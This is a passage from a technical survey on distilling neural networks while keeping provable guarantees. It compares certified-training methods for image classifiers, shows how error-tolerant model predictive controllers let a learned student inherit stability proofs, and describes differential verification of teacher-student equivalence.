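For example, suppose the teacher's feature is 1, the student's feature on the attacked image is 1.2, and the student's IBP interval is 0 to 4. With α = 0.01, the blended interval runs from 1.188 to 1.228, and the penalty is about 0.05. With α = 0.5, it runs from 0.6 to 2.6, and the penalty is 2.56, nearly all of it due to the width of the bounds. The weight β is 5 divided by the number of features (512 on CIFAR-10).

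De Palma compared CC-Dist with CC-IBP, which uses the same loss with β set to zero, and trained six networks with each method. The table gives averages for the students and a single result for each teacher.

| Benchmark | Teacher, standard | CC-IBP, standard | CC-Dist, standard | CC-IBP, certified | CC-Dist, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
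| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 40.30% | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

At 2/255, the verifier proved 64.4% of the first 500 test images safe for one of the students, compared with 1.2% for its teacher. That student's standard accuracy was 81.55%, and its certified accuracy on the full test set was 64.60%.

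The gains from the teacher are more modest. CC-Dist closed over 40% of the gap in standard accuracy between CC-IBP and the teacher on TinyImageNet, about 20% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and only about 4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its improvement in certified accuracy at 8/255 was well within the variation between runs.

### AD-CERT: matching the teacher's probabilities

AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, has a simpler loss. It combines distillation on attacked images with the ordinary IBP loss:

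$$\mathcal{L}_{AD\text{-}CERT}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\Vert\,P_s(x_{adv})\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{IBP}(x,y)$$

$P_t(x)$ is the teacher's probabilities on the unaltered image, and $P_s(x_{adv})$ is the student's on the attacked one. This is MTL-IBP with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label in the attack term. The IBP term still uses the true label.

The loss is not expressive in the strict sense, because the distillation term can exceed the worst-case loss. For example, if there are two classes and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 60%, while the student gives it 99% even under attack, the student's classification loss is only 0.01 but the distillation term is about 1.2.

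Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target for the margin makes the loss smoother. A true label provides no such target, because the attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If a teacher instead gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 5%, the loss is lowest when the student's margin between them is ln 18, about 2.9. A finite target may also help the bounds, since very large margins tend to need large weights, which widen the intervals.

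AD-CERT reached 79.21% standard and 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 40.06% and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. In both cases, its certified accuracy was slightly higher than CC-Dist's, but its standard accuracy was lower.

At 8/255, the student's standard accuracy was 53.69%, almost 20 points below its teacher's 73.55%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only about 5 points lower, at 36.69% compared with 41.99%. Most of the loss in standard accuracy therefore came from a drop in the share of images classified correctly only when they were not attacked, from 31.6% for the teacher to 17.0% for the student. The student's certified accuracy was 35.84%, so the verifier proved it robust on nearly every image that survived the attacks.

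### The two methods under one setup

Melis and colleagues also ran both methods in the same software, with the same teachers and verifier and the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. They added a variant, RSLAD-CERT, that matches the teacher's probabilities on unaltered images as well as attacked ones.

| Benchmark | Method | Standard | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
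| | RSLAD-CERT | 79.87% | 68.27% | 64.36% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| | RSLAD-CERT | 53.95% | 36.50% | 35.19% |
| | CC-Dist | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
| | RSLAD-CERT | 41.39% | 30.90% | 27.14% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on every benchmark, leading CC-Dist by up to 5.4 points. But the CC-Dist network at 2/255 is unusually hard to verify. About 10% of the images withstood AutoAttack but were not certified, compared with 3% for AD-CERT. The CC-Dist network's certified accuracy is also 4.6 points below the average De Palma reported for the same method, and on TinyImageNet the shortfall is 4 points. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that tuning CC-Dist further, or choosing another teacher, might narrow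 its gap with AD-CERT.

Comparing each method's best results is fairer to CC-Dist. In that comparison, AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 is half a point higher than CC-Dist's, but its standard accuracy is 2.3 points lower. The evidence for AD-CERT is somewhat better at 8/255. Melis and colleagues tried four teachers there, and AD-CERT had the higher certified accuracy with each, by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

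### What the teacher contributes

De Palma varied the teacher and the way the student learns from it. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with one network per variant.

| Variant | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher (CC-IBP) | 79.51% | 63.50% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| Match features on unaltered images only | 81.52% | 64.50% |
| Teacher trained without attacks | 81.48% | 62.52% |
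| Match output probabilities instead of features | 80.61% | 63.65% |

A teacher trained without attacks raised the student's standard accuracy as much as a robust teacher did, but it lowered certified accuracy by a point compared with having no teacher. Only the robust teacher improved both. Presumably, its features depend less on details that small changes to the input can erase, so the student can match them more easily without becoming harder to certify.

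Matching the teacher only on unaltered images worked about as well as the full method. Without a certified loss, a student trained to copy a teacher's outputs on unaltered images had lost most of the teacher's robustness. In CC-Dist, the CC-IBP term already makes the student robust, so the distillation term does not have to.

The teacher therefore supplies accuracy and useful features, and the certificate comes from the student's own loss and a new proof. Certified accuracy depends on the balance between the two terms. When De Palma raised β at 2/255, the student's standard and empirical robust accuracy kept rising, but its certified accuracy peaked and then fell. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight of the IBP term in AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, certified accuracy also improved at first and then dropped sharply, while accuracy under attack continued to rise.

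A more accurate teacher doesn't necessarily produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, De Palma tried a ResNet-18 teacher with 50.90% standard accuracy in place of the usual one with 47.18%. The student's standard accuracy fell from 44.08% to 43.03%, and its certified accuracy fell from 27.40% to 26.09%. The ResNet-18 had trained for fewer passes, and the features of a network with a different design may also be harder for the student to match.

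In the original proposal, a slow, trusted model teaches a fast one, but the teacher in these experiments has the same architecture as the student and is no slower or more trustworthy. It does not need to be trusted, because a bad teacher can make the student less accurate or harder to prove but cannot make a false proof pass the verifier.

The student answers quickly, but proving its answers is slow. De Palma estimates that verifying a CC-Dist student on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 30 hours at 2/255, or 11 seconds per image, and notes that this rules out checking each input in a real-time system. The 64.60% therefore estimates how often a new picture of the same kind would be provably safe, but an operator without time to run the verifier does not know which pictures those are. An application that needs a certificate with every answer may do better with a plain IBP-trained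 network, since computing interval bounds takes only about twice the work of running the network.

### When the teacher already has certificates

Before developing RRM, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati used distillation for a different purpose, to shorten training. In their 2022 method, Certified Robustness Transfer, the teacher is itself certifiably robust. Certified training is slow, and developers have to repeat it whenever they change the architecture or add data. If they already have a certifiably robust network, they can instead train its successor to match its outputs, which takes much less computation. On CIFAR-10, this was about eight times faster on average, with comparable certified robustness.

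The certificates in that work come from randomised smoothing. The classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and a large enough majority gives a statistical guarantee that no small change to the input can overturn the result. As De Palma notes, randomised smoothing works best when the limit is on the overall size of a change rather than on the change to each pixel, so the results are not directly comparable with those of CC-Dist and AD-CERT.

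The student still needs its own certificate, which requires sampling its votes on noisy copies and computing a new bound. The two approaches also have opposite effects on training time. CC-Dist took almost 70% longer than CC-IBP on TinyImageNet, including the time to train the teacher.

### SortNet and the limits of interval bounds

SortNet, a network from 2022, has the best certified accuracy at 8/255 and needs neither a teacher nor IBP. Its architecture is 1-Lipschitz, which here means that if no input value changes by more than ε, no output changes by more than ε. If the correct class leads every other class by more than 2ε, no allowed change can alter the answer, and one run of the network is enough to prove it.

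SortNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 40.39%, compared with 35.84% for AD-CERT, and its standard accuracy of 54.84% is also slightly higher. A better verifier could not close this gap, because AD-CERT's student is only 36.69% accurate under AutoAttack. At 2/255, SortNet is far behind, with 67.72% standard and 56.94% certified accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at the larger radius and suggests distilling robust teachers into Lipschitz networks instead.

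Mirman, Baader and Vechev showed in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval bounds cannot prove. But the same researchers had proved in 2020 that for any continuous function and any tolerance, some network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range.

The two theorems are compatible because the 2020 theorem allows a new network for each tolerance, while the 2021 theorem fixes the network first and then allows a specification chosen to target its weak point. Neither theorem settles how well IBP-based training can do on CIFAR-10. Gradient descent may not find a suitable network even if one exists, and an unprovable specification may not be one that anybody cares about. De Palma also cites theoretical work showing that networks trained with tighter bounds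 can represent more functions, but the difficulty of optimising those bounds has so far outweighed this advantage.

### Doubts about the comparisons

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that the usual comparisons between these methods are unreliable. Each method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy through α and many other settings, but most papers report only one point on that trade-off, often after tuning by hand. So a new method may look better only because its developers tuned it more carefully.

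They gave four established methods the same automated search, with 300 training runs per method on each benchmark. For each method they looked for the set of settings at which neither accuracy could improve without lowering the other. To save time, the search used a fast incomplete verifier, and they ran branch and bound only on the most promising networks. They did not test distillation, but their results for methods without a teacher can be set beside those of CC-Dist and AD-CERT:

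| Benchmark | Method | Teacher | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | Yes | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| | AD-CERT | Yes | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| | SABR, retuned | No | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | No | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | Yes | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| | AD-CERT | Yes | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | No | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| | IBP, retuned | No | 50.98% | 35.35% |
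| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | Yes | 43.78% | 27.88% |
| | AD-CERT | Yes | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| | SABR, retuned | No | 40.61% | 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | No | 39.75% | 30.67% |

Much of the apparent benefit of a teacher disappears. At 2/255, SABR without a teacher comes within half a point of CC-Dist in both standard and certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, retuned SABR beats AD-CERT on both, and retuned MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy in the table by almost two points, though CC-Dist still has the highest standard accuracy. At 8/255, plain IBP, the oldest method, is only half a point behind AD-CERT in certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

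Many of the remaining differences are also too small to interpret. Kaulen and colleagues disregard differences of up to half a point, because results vary by about that much when training is repeated with different random seeds. AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist at 2/255 is 0.48 points, just under that threshold.

All these figures are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings based on results on the test images. De Palma did so, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. When they chose settings using held-out training images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The retuned methods may have gained more from this practice than the distilled ones, because a search over 300 runs has more chances to find settings that happen to suit the test images.

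De Palma's own comparison remains the best evidence that a teacher helps, because it ran CC-Dist and CC-IBP with the same code and nearly the same settings, and averaged each result over six networks. It shows that distillation improves one reasonably tuned method by one to three points of standard accuracy. Nobody has yet run a search as thorough as the one by Kaulen and colleagues with a teacher, so it is unknown whether distillation would still improve a method after such a search.

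## Passing on a guarantee by leaving room for the student's errors

A certified image classifier needs its own proof, however good its teacher is, but in control engineering a proof about the teacher can also cover the student. Engineers design the teacher to tolerate small errors, then check that the student's errors stay within that tolerance.

### A controller that plans at every step

Model predictive control (MPC) controls a machine or process by solving an optimisation problem at every time step. The controller measures the current state, such as the temperature and concentration in a chemical reactor, and uses a mathematical model to predict the effects of different input sequences. It looks for the sequence that minimises a chosen objective while keeping every predicted state within set limits. It applies only the first input of that sequence, then measures the new state and solves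 the problem again.

Under standard assumptions, engineers can prove that an MPC controller respects its limits and brings the system to its target. Every plan has to end in a small region around the target where a simple backup controller provably works. After the first input, the rest of the old plan plus one step of the backup controller is still a valid plan, so the next problem always has a solution. Let $V(x_t)$ be the cost of the best plan from state $x_t$, and $\ell(x_t,u_t)$ the cost of the current step. Then

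$$V(x_{t+1}) \le V(x_t) - \ell(x_t,u_t)$$

because the leftover plan no longer has to pay for the step just taken, and the best new plan costs no more than the leftover one. Each step away from the target has a positive cost, so $V$ keeps falling until the system gets there.

The drawback is speed. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, note that the time between decisions has shrunk from hours in the process industry to milliseconds or microseconds in robotics and power electronics. For linear systems, engineers can compute the controller's response to every state in advance, but the resulting table becomes unmanageable with more state variables and limits. A neural network trained on the controller's outputs is a compact alternative, but it does not reproduce them exactly.

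### A teacher that tolerates errors

The best plan often runs right along a limit, where even a tiny error would break it. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, therefore start by changing the teacher. They design an MPC controller $\pi_{MPC}$ that still works if something disturbs its input at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\;\pi_{MPC}(x_t)+d_t\big),\qquad |d_t|\le\eta$$

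Here $f$ is the model of the system and η is the largest error the design must tolerate. The controller plans within tighter limits than the real ones. If an error could raise the water in a tank by a centimetre, for example, the controller plans to stay at least a centimetre below the rim. Errors early in a plan affect everything after them, so the limits tighten further for later steps.

With these tighter limits, Hertneck and colleagues prove that the system respects the real limits and settles near its target under any disturbance of size η or less, whatever its source. A student whose input is always within η of the teacher's behaves exactly like the teacher under such a disturbance, so the theorem applies to the student without a new stability proof.

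Melis and colleagues' condition for classifiers has the same form, requiring every logit to be within half the teacher's margin. But a classifier's margin varies from image to image, while a control engineer can choose η.

A larger η makes the student easier to train but leaves the teacher less room to plan. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) designed a drone controller to tolerate thrust errors of 3 newtons, with thrust limited to 30 newtons in either direction. By the end of a 30-step plan, this tolerance had cut the permitted range of altitudes by 31% and the range of velocities by 37%.

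Hertneck and colleagues tested their method on a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables and a coolant flow between 0 and 2. They allowed an error of η = 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of the flow's range. Their formula tightens the state limits by about 27% over the 180-step plan. An older tightening method would have allowed an error of at most $10^{-41}$ on the same reactor, far too small for any network to achieve.

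### Testing whole trajectories

Hertneck and colleagues trained a small network on the teacher's answers at 1.6 million states, spaced evenly over the region where the teacher can find a plan. Training does not guarantee that the student stays within η of the teacher everywhere, so they tested it. They drew random start states, let the student control the simulated reactor from each one, and computed the teacher's input at every state the reactor reached. A trajectory passed only if the student's input stayed within η of the teacher's at every step until the reactor reached the region around the target, where the backup controller can take over.

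The unit of the test is a whole trajectory because successive states depend on one another, while trajectories from independent start states do not. If a share $\tilde\mu$ of $p$ trajectories passes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the true share μ, with confidence $1-\delta$:

$$\mu \;\ge\; \tilde\mu - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2p}}$$

The inequality holds whatever the true share is, which makes it loose when failures are rare. If no trajectory fails, a much tighter bound applies. A student with failure rate $q$ passes $p$ independent tests with probability $(1-q)^p$. Setting this to 0.01 gives $q \approx 4.6/p$, the 99% version of the $3/n$ rule for 95% confidence.

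| Trajectories | Hoeffding margin at 99% confidence | Exact bound on the failure rate if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.1 points | 0.46% |
| 10,000 | 1.6 points | 0.046% |
| 100,000 | 0.51 points | 0.0046% |
| 4.6 million | 0.076 points | 0.0001% |

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 4.6 million trajectories without a failure. With Hoeffding's inequality alone it would take about 2.6 trillion.

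On the reactor, 99.87% of 34,980 trajectories passed. The Hoeffding margin is 0.87 percentage points, so Hertneck and colleagues conclude with 99% confidence that at least 99% of trajectories stay within the tolerance. About 45 trajectories failed, and an exact calculation from that count gives a stronger result, a failure rate below 0.2%.

The procedure has a statistical flaw. It adds trajectories until the test passes, but Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the number of trajectories is fixed in advance. Repeated testing gives a bad student more chances to pass by luck. This hardly matters here because the exact bound is far below 1%, but it could matter for a student close to the threshold.

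The student was more than 200 times faster than the teacher, at 3 milliseconds per decision compared with 0.71 seconds on average. The reactor model moves in steps of 0.1 seconds, so the teacher was too slow to control it in real time on that computer. Preparing the student took about 500 hours on a four-core PC.

Most of the preparation is running the slow teacher, which limits how rare a failure this test can rule out. If a trajectory has 100 steps and the teacher needs 0.71 seconds for each, 4.6 million trajectories take about ten years on one machine. Many machines can share the work, but ruling out failures that are ten times rarer takes ten times as much of it.

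The bound applies to start states drawn from the distribution used in the test, which here was uniform over all the states where the teacher has a plan, but it does not cover each state individually. If the student fails from only 0.1% of start states but a plant starts from one of them every morning, the student leaves the tolerance every morning. The theorem then no longer applies, although this need not cause an accident, because staying within η is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A guarantee for every state requires a proof that the student is never more than η from the teacher, which Schwan and colleagues obtain for some controllers.

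The simulated reactor, unlike a real one, also follows its model exactly. According to Alsmeier and colleagues, a later version of the method tests for imitation errors and model errors together. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, report that other researchers have applied the statistical test in hardware experiments.

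### Errors that compound

The student, not the teacher, chose the inputs in Hertneck and colleagues' test, which matters because a student's actions affect which states it reaches next. If a driving network learns only from an expert who stays in the middle of the lane, it gets no examples of returning from the edge. A small steering error then takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, where the network is likely to make a larger error, and so on. Testing the network on the expert's trajectories would not reveal the problem.

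Suppose a student has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step in familiar states, and one mistake spoils all the remaining steps. On average, a run of 100 steps then has about 5 spoiled steps, and a run of 200 has about 19, because there are twice as many chances to go wrong and each mistake lasts about twice as long. The number of spoiled steps grows roughly with the square of the run's length, until mistakes become so likely that most runs contain one. If the student could recover immediately, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

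Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced the standard remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), in 2011. The trainer lets the student act and records the states it reaches. The teacher labels those states with the actions it would have taken, and the trainer adds them to the data, retrains the student and repeats the process. The student thus learns to recover from its own mistakes. In their analysis, the student's total error grows in proportion to the length of the run, provided that the teacher could recover from any single mistake with limited additional error.

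DAgger suits a slow teacher because the teacher can label states hours after the student's run. But it cannot label every state. In one system of two water tanks, the solver found a valid plan for only 6,372 of 10,000 random states. If the student reaches a state from which no plan respects the limits, no label can keep the system within them.

DAgger also improves average performance without bounding the error at any particular state, so it does not replace the test against η. Hertneck and colleagues did not need it, since their grid already covered the states the student could drift into. Their tolerant design also stops errors from compounding, because the theorem guarantees that the reactor stays in the region where the teacher has a plan as long as each error is at most η. With more state variables, such a grid becomes too large, and labeling only the states the student visits makes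 more sense.

Another way to get recovery examples is to disturb the teacher. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) uses an MPC algorithm to compute the most harmful disturbances and inject them into the teacher's demonstrations, so the student sees the teacher recover from dangerous states. In simulations and on real hardware, this made the student significantly safer without making it worse at its task.

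Some errors also do more damage than others, but a loss based only on the distance between the student's control input and the teacher's doesn't account for this. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) describes a steering network whose teacher also evaluates the student's choices. The teacher takes the student's input as the first step of a plan, optimises the remaining steps and computes the total cost. The student therefore learns to avoid the deviations that lead to a high total cost. The researchers tested the resulting controller, together with a certification method, on a real vehicle.

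### Replacing random tests with dense training data

Alsmeier and colleagues keep the tolerant teacher but replace the statistical test. They limit how fast the inputs of teacher and student can change from one state to the next. If the two nearly agree at a training state $x^*$, they cannot be far apart at a nearby state $x$:

$$\lVert\pi_{MPC}(x)-\pi_{NN}(x)\rVert \;\le\; (L_{MPC}+L_{NN})\,\lVert x-x^*\rVert+\epsilon_D$$

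$L_{MPC}$ and $L_{NN}$ are the steepest slopes of the teacher and the student, and $\epsilon_D$ is the largest error on the training data. For a simulated reactor with four state variables, the researchers set the tolerance to 0.05, a tenth of the input's range. With slopes of 3.15 and 3.5 and a training error of up to 0.01, every state had to be within 0.006 of a training state, which took 6.4 million training states.

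The student needed 0.59 milliseconds per decision, compared with 20.73 for the teacher. The student's largest error in 16,000 test decisions was 0.00086, almost 60 times smaller than the tolerance, so the formula greatly overstates the actual error.

The result is less certain than the word "certified" in the title suggests. The student's slope limit is a true upper bound computed from the network's weights, but the teacher's slope is estimated from 10,000 states, and the formula could fail wherever the teacher is steeper than the estimate. The teacher's response can also change abruptly where different limits come into play, so the formula requires the nearby training state to be on the same side of any such boundary. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense data alone does not ensure this.

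The method also quickly becomes impractical for larger systems. At this spacing, each extra state variable with the same range multiplies the number of training states by about 67, so adding two variables would require about 29 billion states. In *Data-driven learning of feedback maps for explicit robust predictive control*, Ganguly, Gupta and Chatterjee (2025) also fix a uniform error bound in advance and design the controller to allow for it, in their case for linear systems.

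### Correcting or rejecting the student's plans

A student too inaccurate to meet any reasonable η may still be useful if the controller corrects its plans. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, trained a network to produce ten-step plans for the two water tanks. Its plans respected all the limits for only 38.56% of the start states it had trained on.

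The researchers then adjusted each plan in up to ten rounds. Each round approximated the tanks' behaviour near the current plan with linear equations and found a small change that brought the plan within the limits. This raised the share of valid plans to 99.92%, leaving about five failures among 6,372 states. The corrected controller took 1.3 milliseconds per decision on average, compared with 140 for the full solver and 0.04 for the network alone.

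A valid plan may still fail to bring the tanks to their target levels. Wang and colleagues prove that the tanks will reach them if the corrected plans are only slightly worse than the best ones at every state. They use random samples to estimate a bound on this gap, with 99% confidence in each region that the bound holds for at least 95% of states. They note that this does not by itself prove stability, because the theorem requires the bound to hold at every state.

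The exceptions matter because they may all lie in the same place. Trajectories that approach the same target pass through the same small area around it. If the bound fails there, it may fail on nearly every trajectory, even though the area contains far fewer than 5% of all states. Hertneck and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling whole trajectories and counting a trajectory as a failure if the bound failed at any state on it.

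Hose and colleagues do not need a bound on the student's error. Their network outputs a complete plan, which the controller simulates before acting. The controller uses the plan only if it respects every limit, ends in the region around the target and has a cost no higher than that of the rest of the previous plan. Otherwise, it continues with the previous plan and adds one step of the backup controller at the end. The cost then falls at every step for the same reason as in ordinary MPC, however bad the network is.

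This guarantee covers every trajectory that starts with a valid plan, as long as the real system follows the model. Hose and colleagues prefer it to the statistical test because that test always leaves some chance of failure, and because a small uniform error is hard to achieve on large systems. The check simulates only one predicted path, so unlike De Palma's verifier, it is fast enough to run at every step.

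A poor student now makes the controller less efficient but not less safe, so the student no longer has to imitate a teacher. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) trained networks directly on the control problem's cost function and constraints. It used the slow solver to select start states with a valid plan, but not to label them. In simulations of a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle avoiding obstacles and a robot arm, the controller accepted 97.2% to 99.1% of the networks' proposals. Its average cost was within 0.3% of full MPC's in the runs that both completed. Training took at most 1.7 hours on a graphics processor, compared with the 36 to 37 hours that Hose and colleagues reported for each of their systems.

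### Certifying the teacher through the student

Indri, Blohm and colleagues pass a guarantee in the opposite direction, from student to teacher, in *Distillation based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees*. They distil a large classifier that no verifier can handle into a student small enough to verify, and derive how many samples the distillation needs for the student's robustness to imply a guarantee for the teacher. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that it holds with a stated confidence and allows a small share of exceptions. Hertneck and colleagues' result for the reactor has the same form, with 99% confidence and up to 1% of trajectories as exceptions.

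Agreement on random inputs is not enough to transfer robustness, because an attacker can search for altered images on which the two networks differ. Indri and colleagues therefore use distillation that also aligns the two networks' gradients, as KDIGA does. KDIGA students kept only part of their teachers' robustness, and a poor match between the networks is as much of a problem in this direction.

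The student also has to be very small. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) say in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* that this method and related ones work only for networks with hundreds of parameters. A single layer connecting the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to ten classes has 7,850 parameters. A student small enough for these methods is unlikely to match a modern image classifier closely.

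Blohm and colleagues' own method tests only the teacher. They draw random inputs and measure, for each one, the teacher's confidence and the smallest change that flips its answer. By their formula, if none of about 6,800 samples has both high confidence and low robustness, such inputs make up less than 1% of all inputs, with 99% statistical confidence. This sample size covers every combination of confidence threshold and radius at once, and it does not depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels. For one threshold and one radius chosen in advance, 460 samples without a failure would be enough.

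Each measurement still requires either a verifier, which is too slow for large networks, or an attack, which gives a bound that covers only the weaknesses the attack finds.

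## Proving that the student stays close to the teacher on every input

Proving that the student stays within a tolerance of the teacher at every state, not just on most random trajectories, requires reasoning about both models at once.

### Properties of a pair of models

Let $t$ be the teacher, $f$ the student and $X$ the set of inputs that matter. The strictest requirement is that $f(x)=t(x)$ for every $x$ in $X$, which a distilled student will practically never meet. Researchers therefore try to prove weaker properties:

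- ε-equivalence: on every input in $X$, each of the student's outputs is within ε of the teacher's.
- Top-1 equivalence: on every input in $X$, both models rank the same class first.
- δ-Top-1 equivalence: both models rank the same class first on every input in $X$ where the teacher gives some class a probability of at least δ.

The first property suits controllers, and the other two suit classifiers. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) points out that approximate properties such as the first may not be transitive. If each student in a chain is within ε of the model before it, the tenth student may be 10ε away from the original teacher. Top-1 equivalence is transitive, so if it holds at each step, it also holds between the original teacher and the last student.

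A student's scores can be close to the teacher's even when the two predict different classes. If the teacher scores two classes 1.00 and 0.90 and the student scores them 0.92 and 0.98, no score differs by more than 0.08, but the student predicts the second class instead of the first. Conversely, a student whose scores are all ten times the teacher's ranks the classes in the same order, though its scores are far from the teacher's.

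Suppose that throughout a region, the teacher's top score leads every other score by at least $m$, and every student score is within $e$ of the teacher's. The student's score for the teacher's top class is then at most $e$ lower than the teacher's, and its score for any other class is at most $e$ higher. The top class therefore still leads by at least $m-2e$ in the student's scores, so the student picks the same class as the teacher if $m>2e$. Melis and colleagues' condition for a single altered image is the same rule applied at one point.

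Using the rule over a region requires a proof that the teacher's lead is at least $m$ there, and verifiers can rarely supply one for a large network. δ-Top-1 equivalence, which Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, avoids this by leaving out the inputs where the teacher is unsure. If softmax gives a class a probability of at least δ, any rival has at most 1 − δ, so the logit of the top class leads by at least

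$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

This is about 2.2 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. If we prove that every student logit is within 1 of the teacher's, then by the margin rule the two models choose the same class wherever the teacher is more than about 88% confident.

The property is useful only if the teacher's confidence is meaningful. If the teacher is confidently wrong, an equivalent student is wrong too. If the teacher's confidence almost never reaches δ, the property is easy to prove but covers very few inputs.

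### Tracking the difference

In the worst case, comparing two ReLU networks is as hard as verifying one. Finding a violation of ε-equivalence was already known to be NP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same for Top-1 equivalence. Many pairs are easier to compare, however, because the two networks are nearly the same.

An ordinary verifier makes poor use of that similarity. Even if the two networks are joined into one that outputs their difference, the verifier bounds each half almost independently. For example, two neurons might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.95x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Separate bounds put the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.95, which allows a difference of up to 1. The difference could reach 1 only if $x$ were 1 for the first neuron and 0 or less for the second, but both receive the same $x$.

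Differential verification, which Brandon Paulsen and collaborators introduced in 2020, also bounds the difference between the two networks at every layer. Before the ReLU, the two neurons differ by $0.05x$, which is at most 0.05 in size. A ReLU never pushes two values further apart, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.05.

For a whole layer, let $a$ and $b$ be the values entering it in the teacher and the student, and let $W_t$ and $W_f$ be the two weight matrices. Then

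$$W_t a - W_f b = W_t(a-b) + (W_t - W_f)\,b$$

The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference that this layer's weights create. If the next layer multiplies the two neurons' outputs by 2 and 1.9, the difference is at most 2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.195. This is also the true maximum, whereas bounding the two outputs separately gives only a limit of 2.

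At a ReLU, the effect on the difference depends on whether each of the two neurons is on, off or unstable. If both are on, the difference stays the same, and if both are off, it becomes zero. Three of the nine combinations need an extra error term. In these, either both neurons are unstable, or one is unstable and the other is on. Teuber and colleagues built this into a tool called VeryDiff. When its bounds are too loose for a proof, it splits the input region, as in branch and bound.

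They tested VeryDiff on networks paired with pruned copies, which had some neurons or weights removed and, in some cases, were trained further. The table compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. Each query ran on a single processor thread, with a time limit of two minutes for the first two benchmarks and ten minutes for the third.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden layers | Property | Queries | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
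|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | Several, 50 neurons each | Outputs within 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 121 |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 2, 100 neurons each | Outputs within 1 | 701 | 352 | 175 |
| Particle collisions | 16 | 2 or 4, 20 to 80 neurons each | Same class where confident | 1,600 | 77 | 18 |

On queries that both tools proved, VeryDiff was typically about 15 times faster on the aircraft networks and more than 300 times faster on the particle networks. The proof counts are low partly because many of the properties are false. VeryDiff found counterexamples for another 153 aircraft queries, leaving three undecided. In the particle benchmark, 1,427 queries had counterexamples. Many of those pruned networks had become much less accurate, some dropping from about 75% accuracy to 35%.

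Tracking the difference matters most when the networks have many inputs. VeryDiff proved 352 of the MNIST queries with difference tracking and 23 without it, but for the aircraft queries the counts were 150 and 149. In one particle example, VeryDiff took 300 seconds to prove that a pruned network picks the same class wherever the original is at least 90% confident. Without difference tracking, it had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes.

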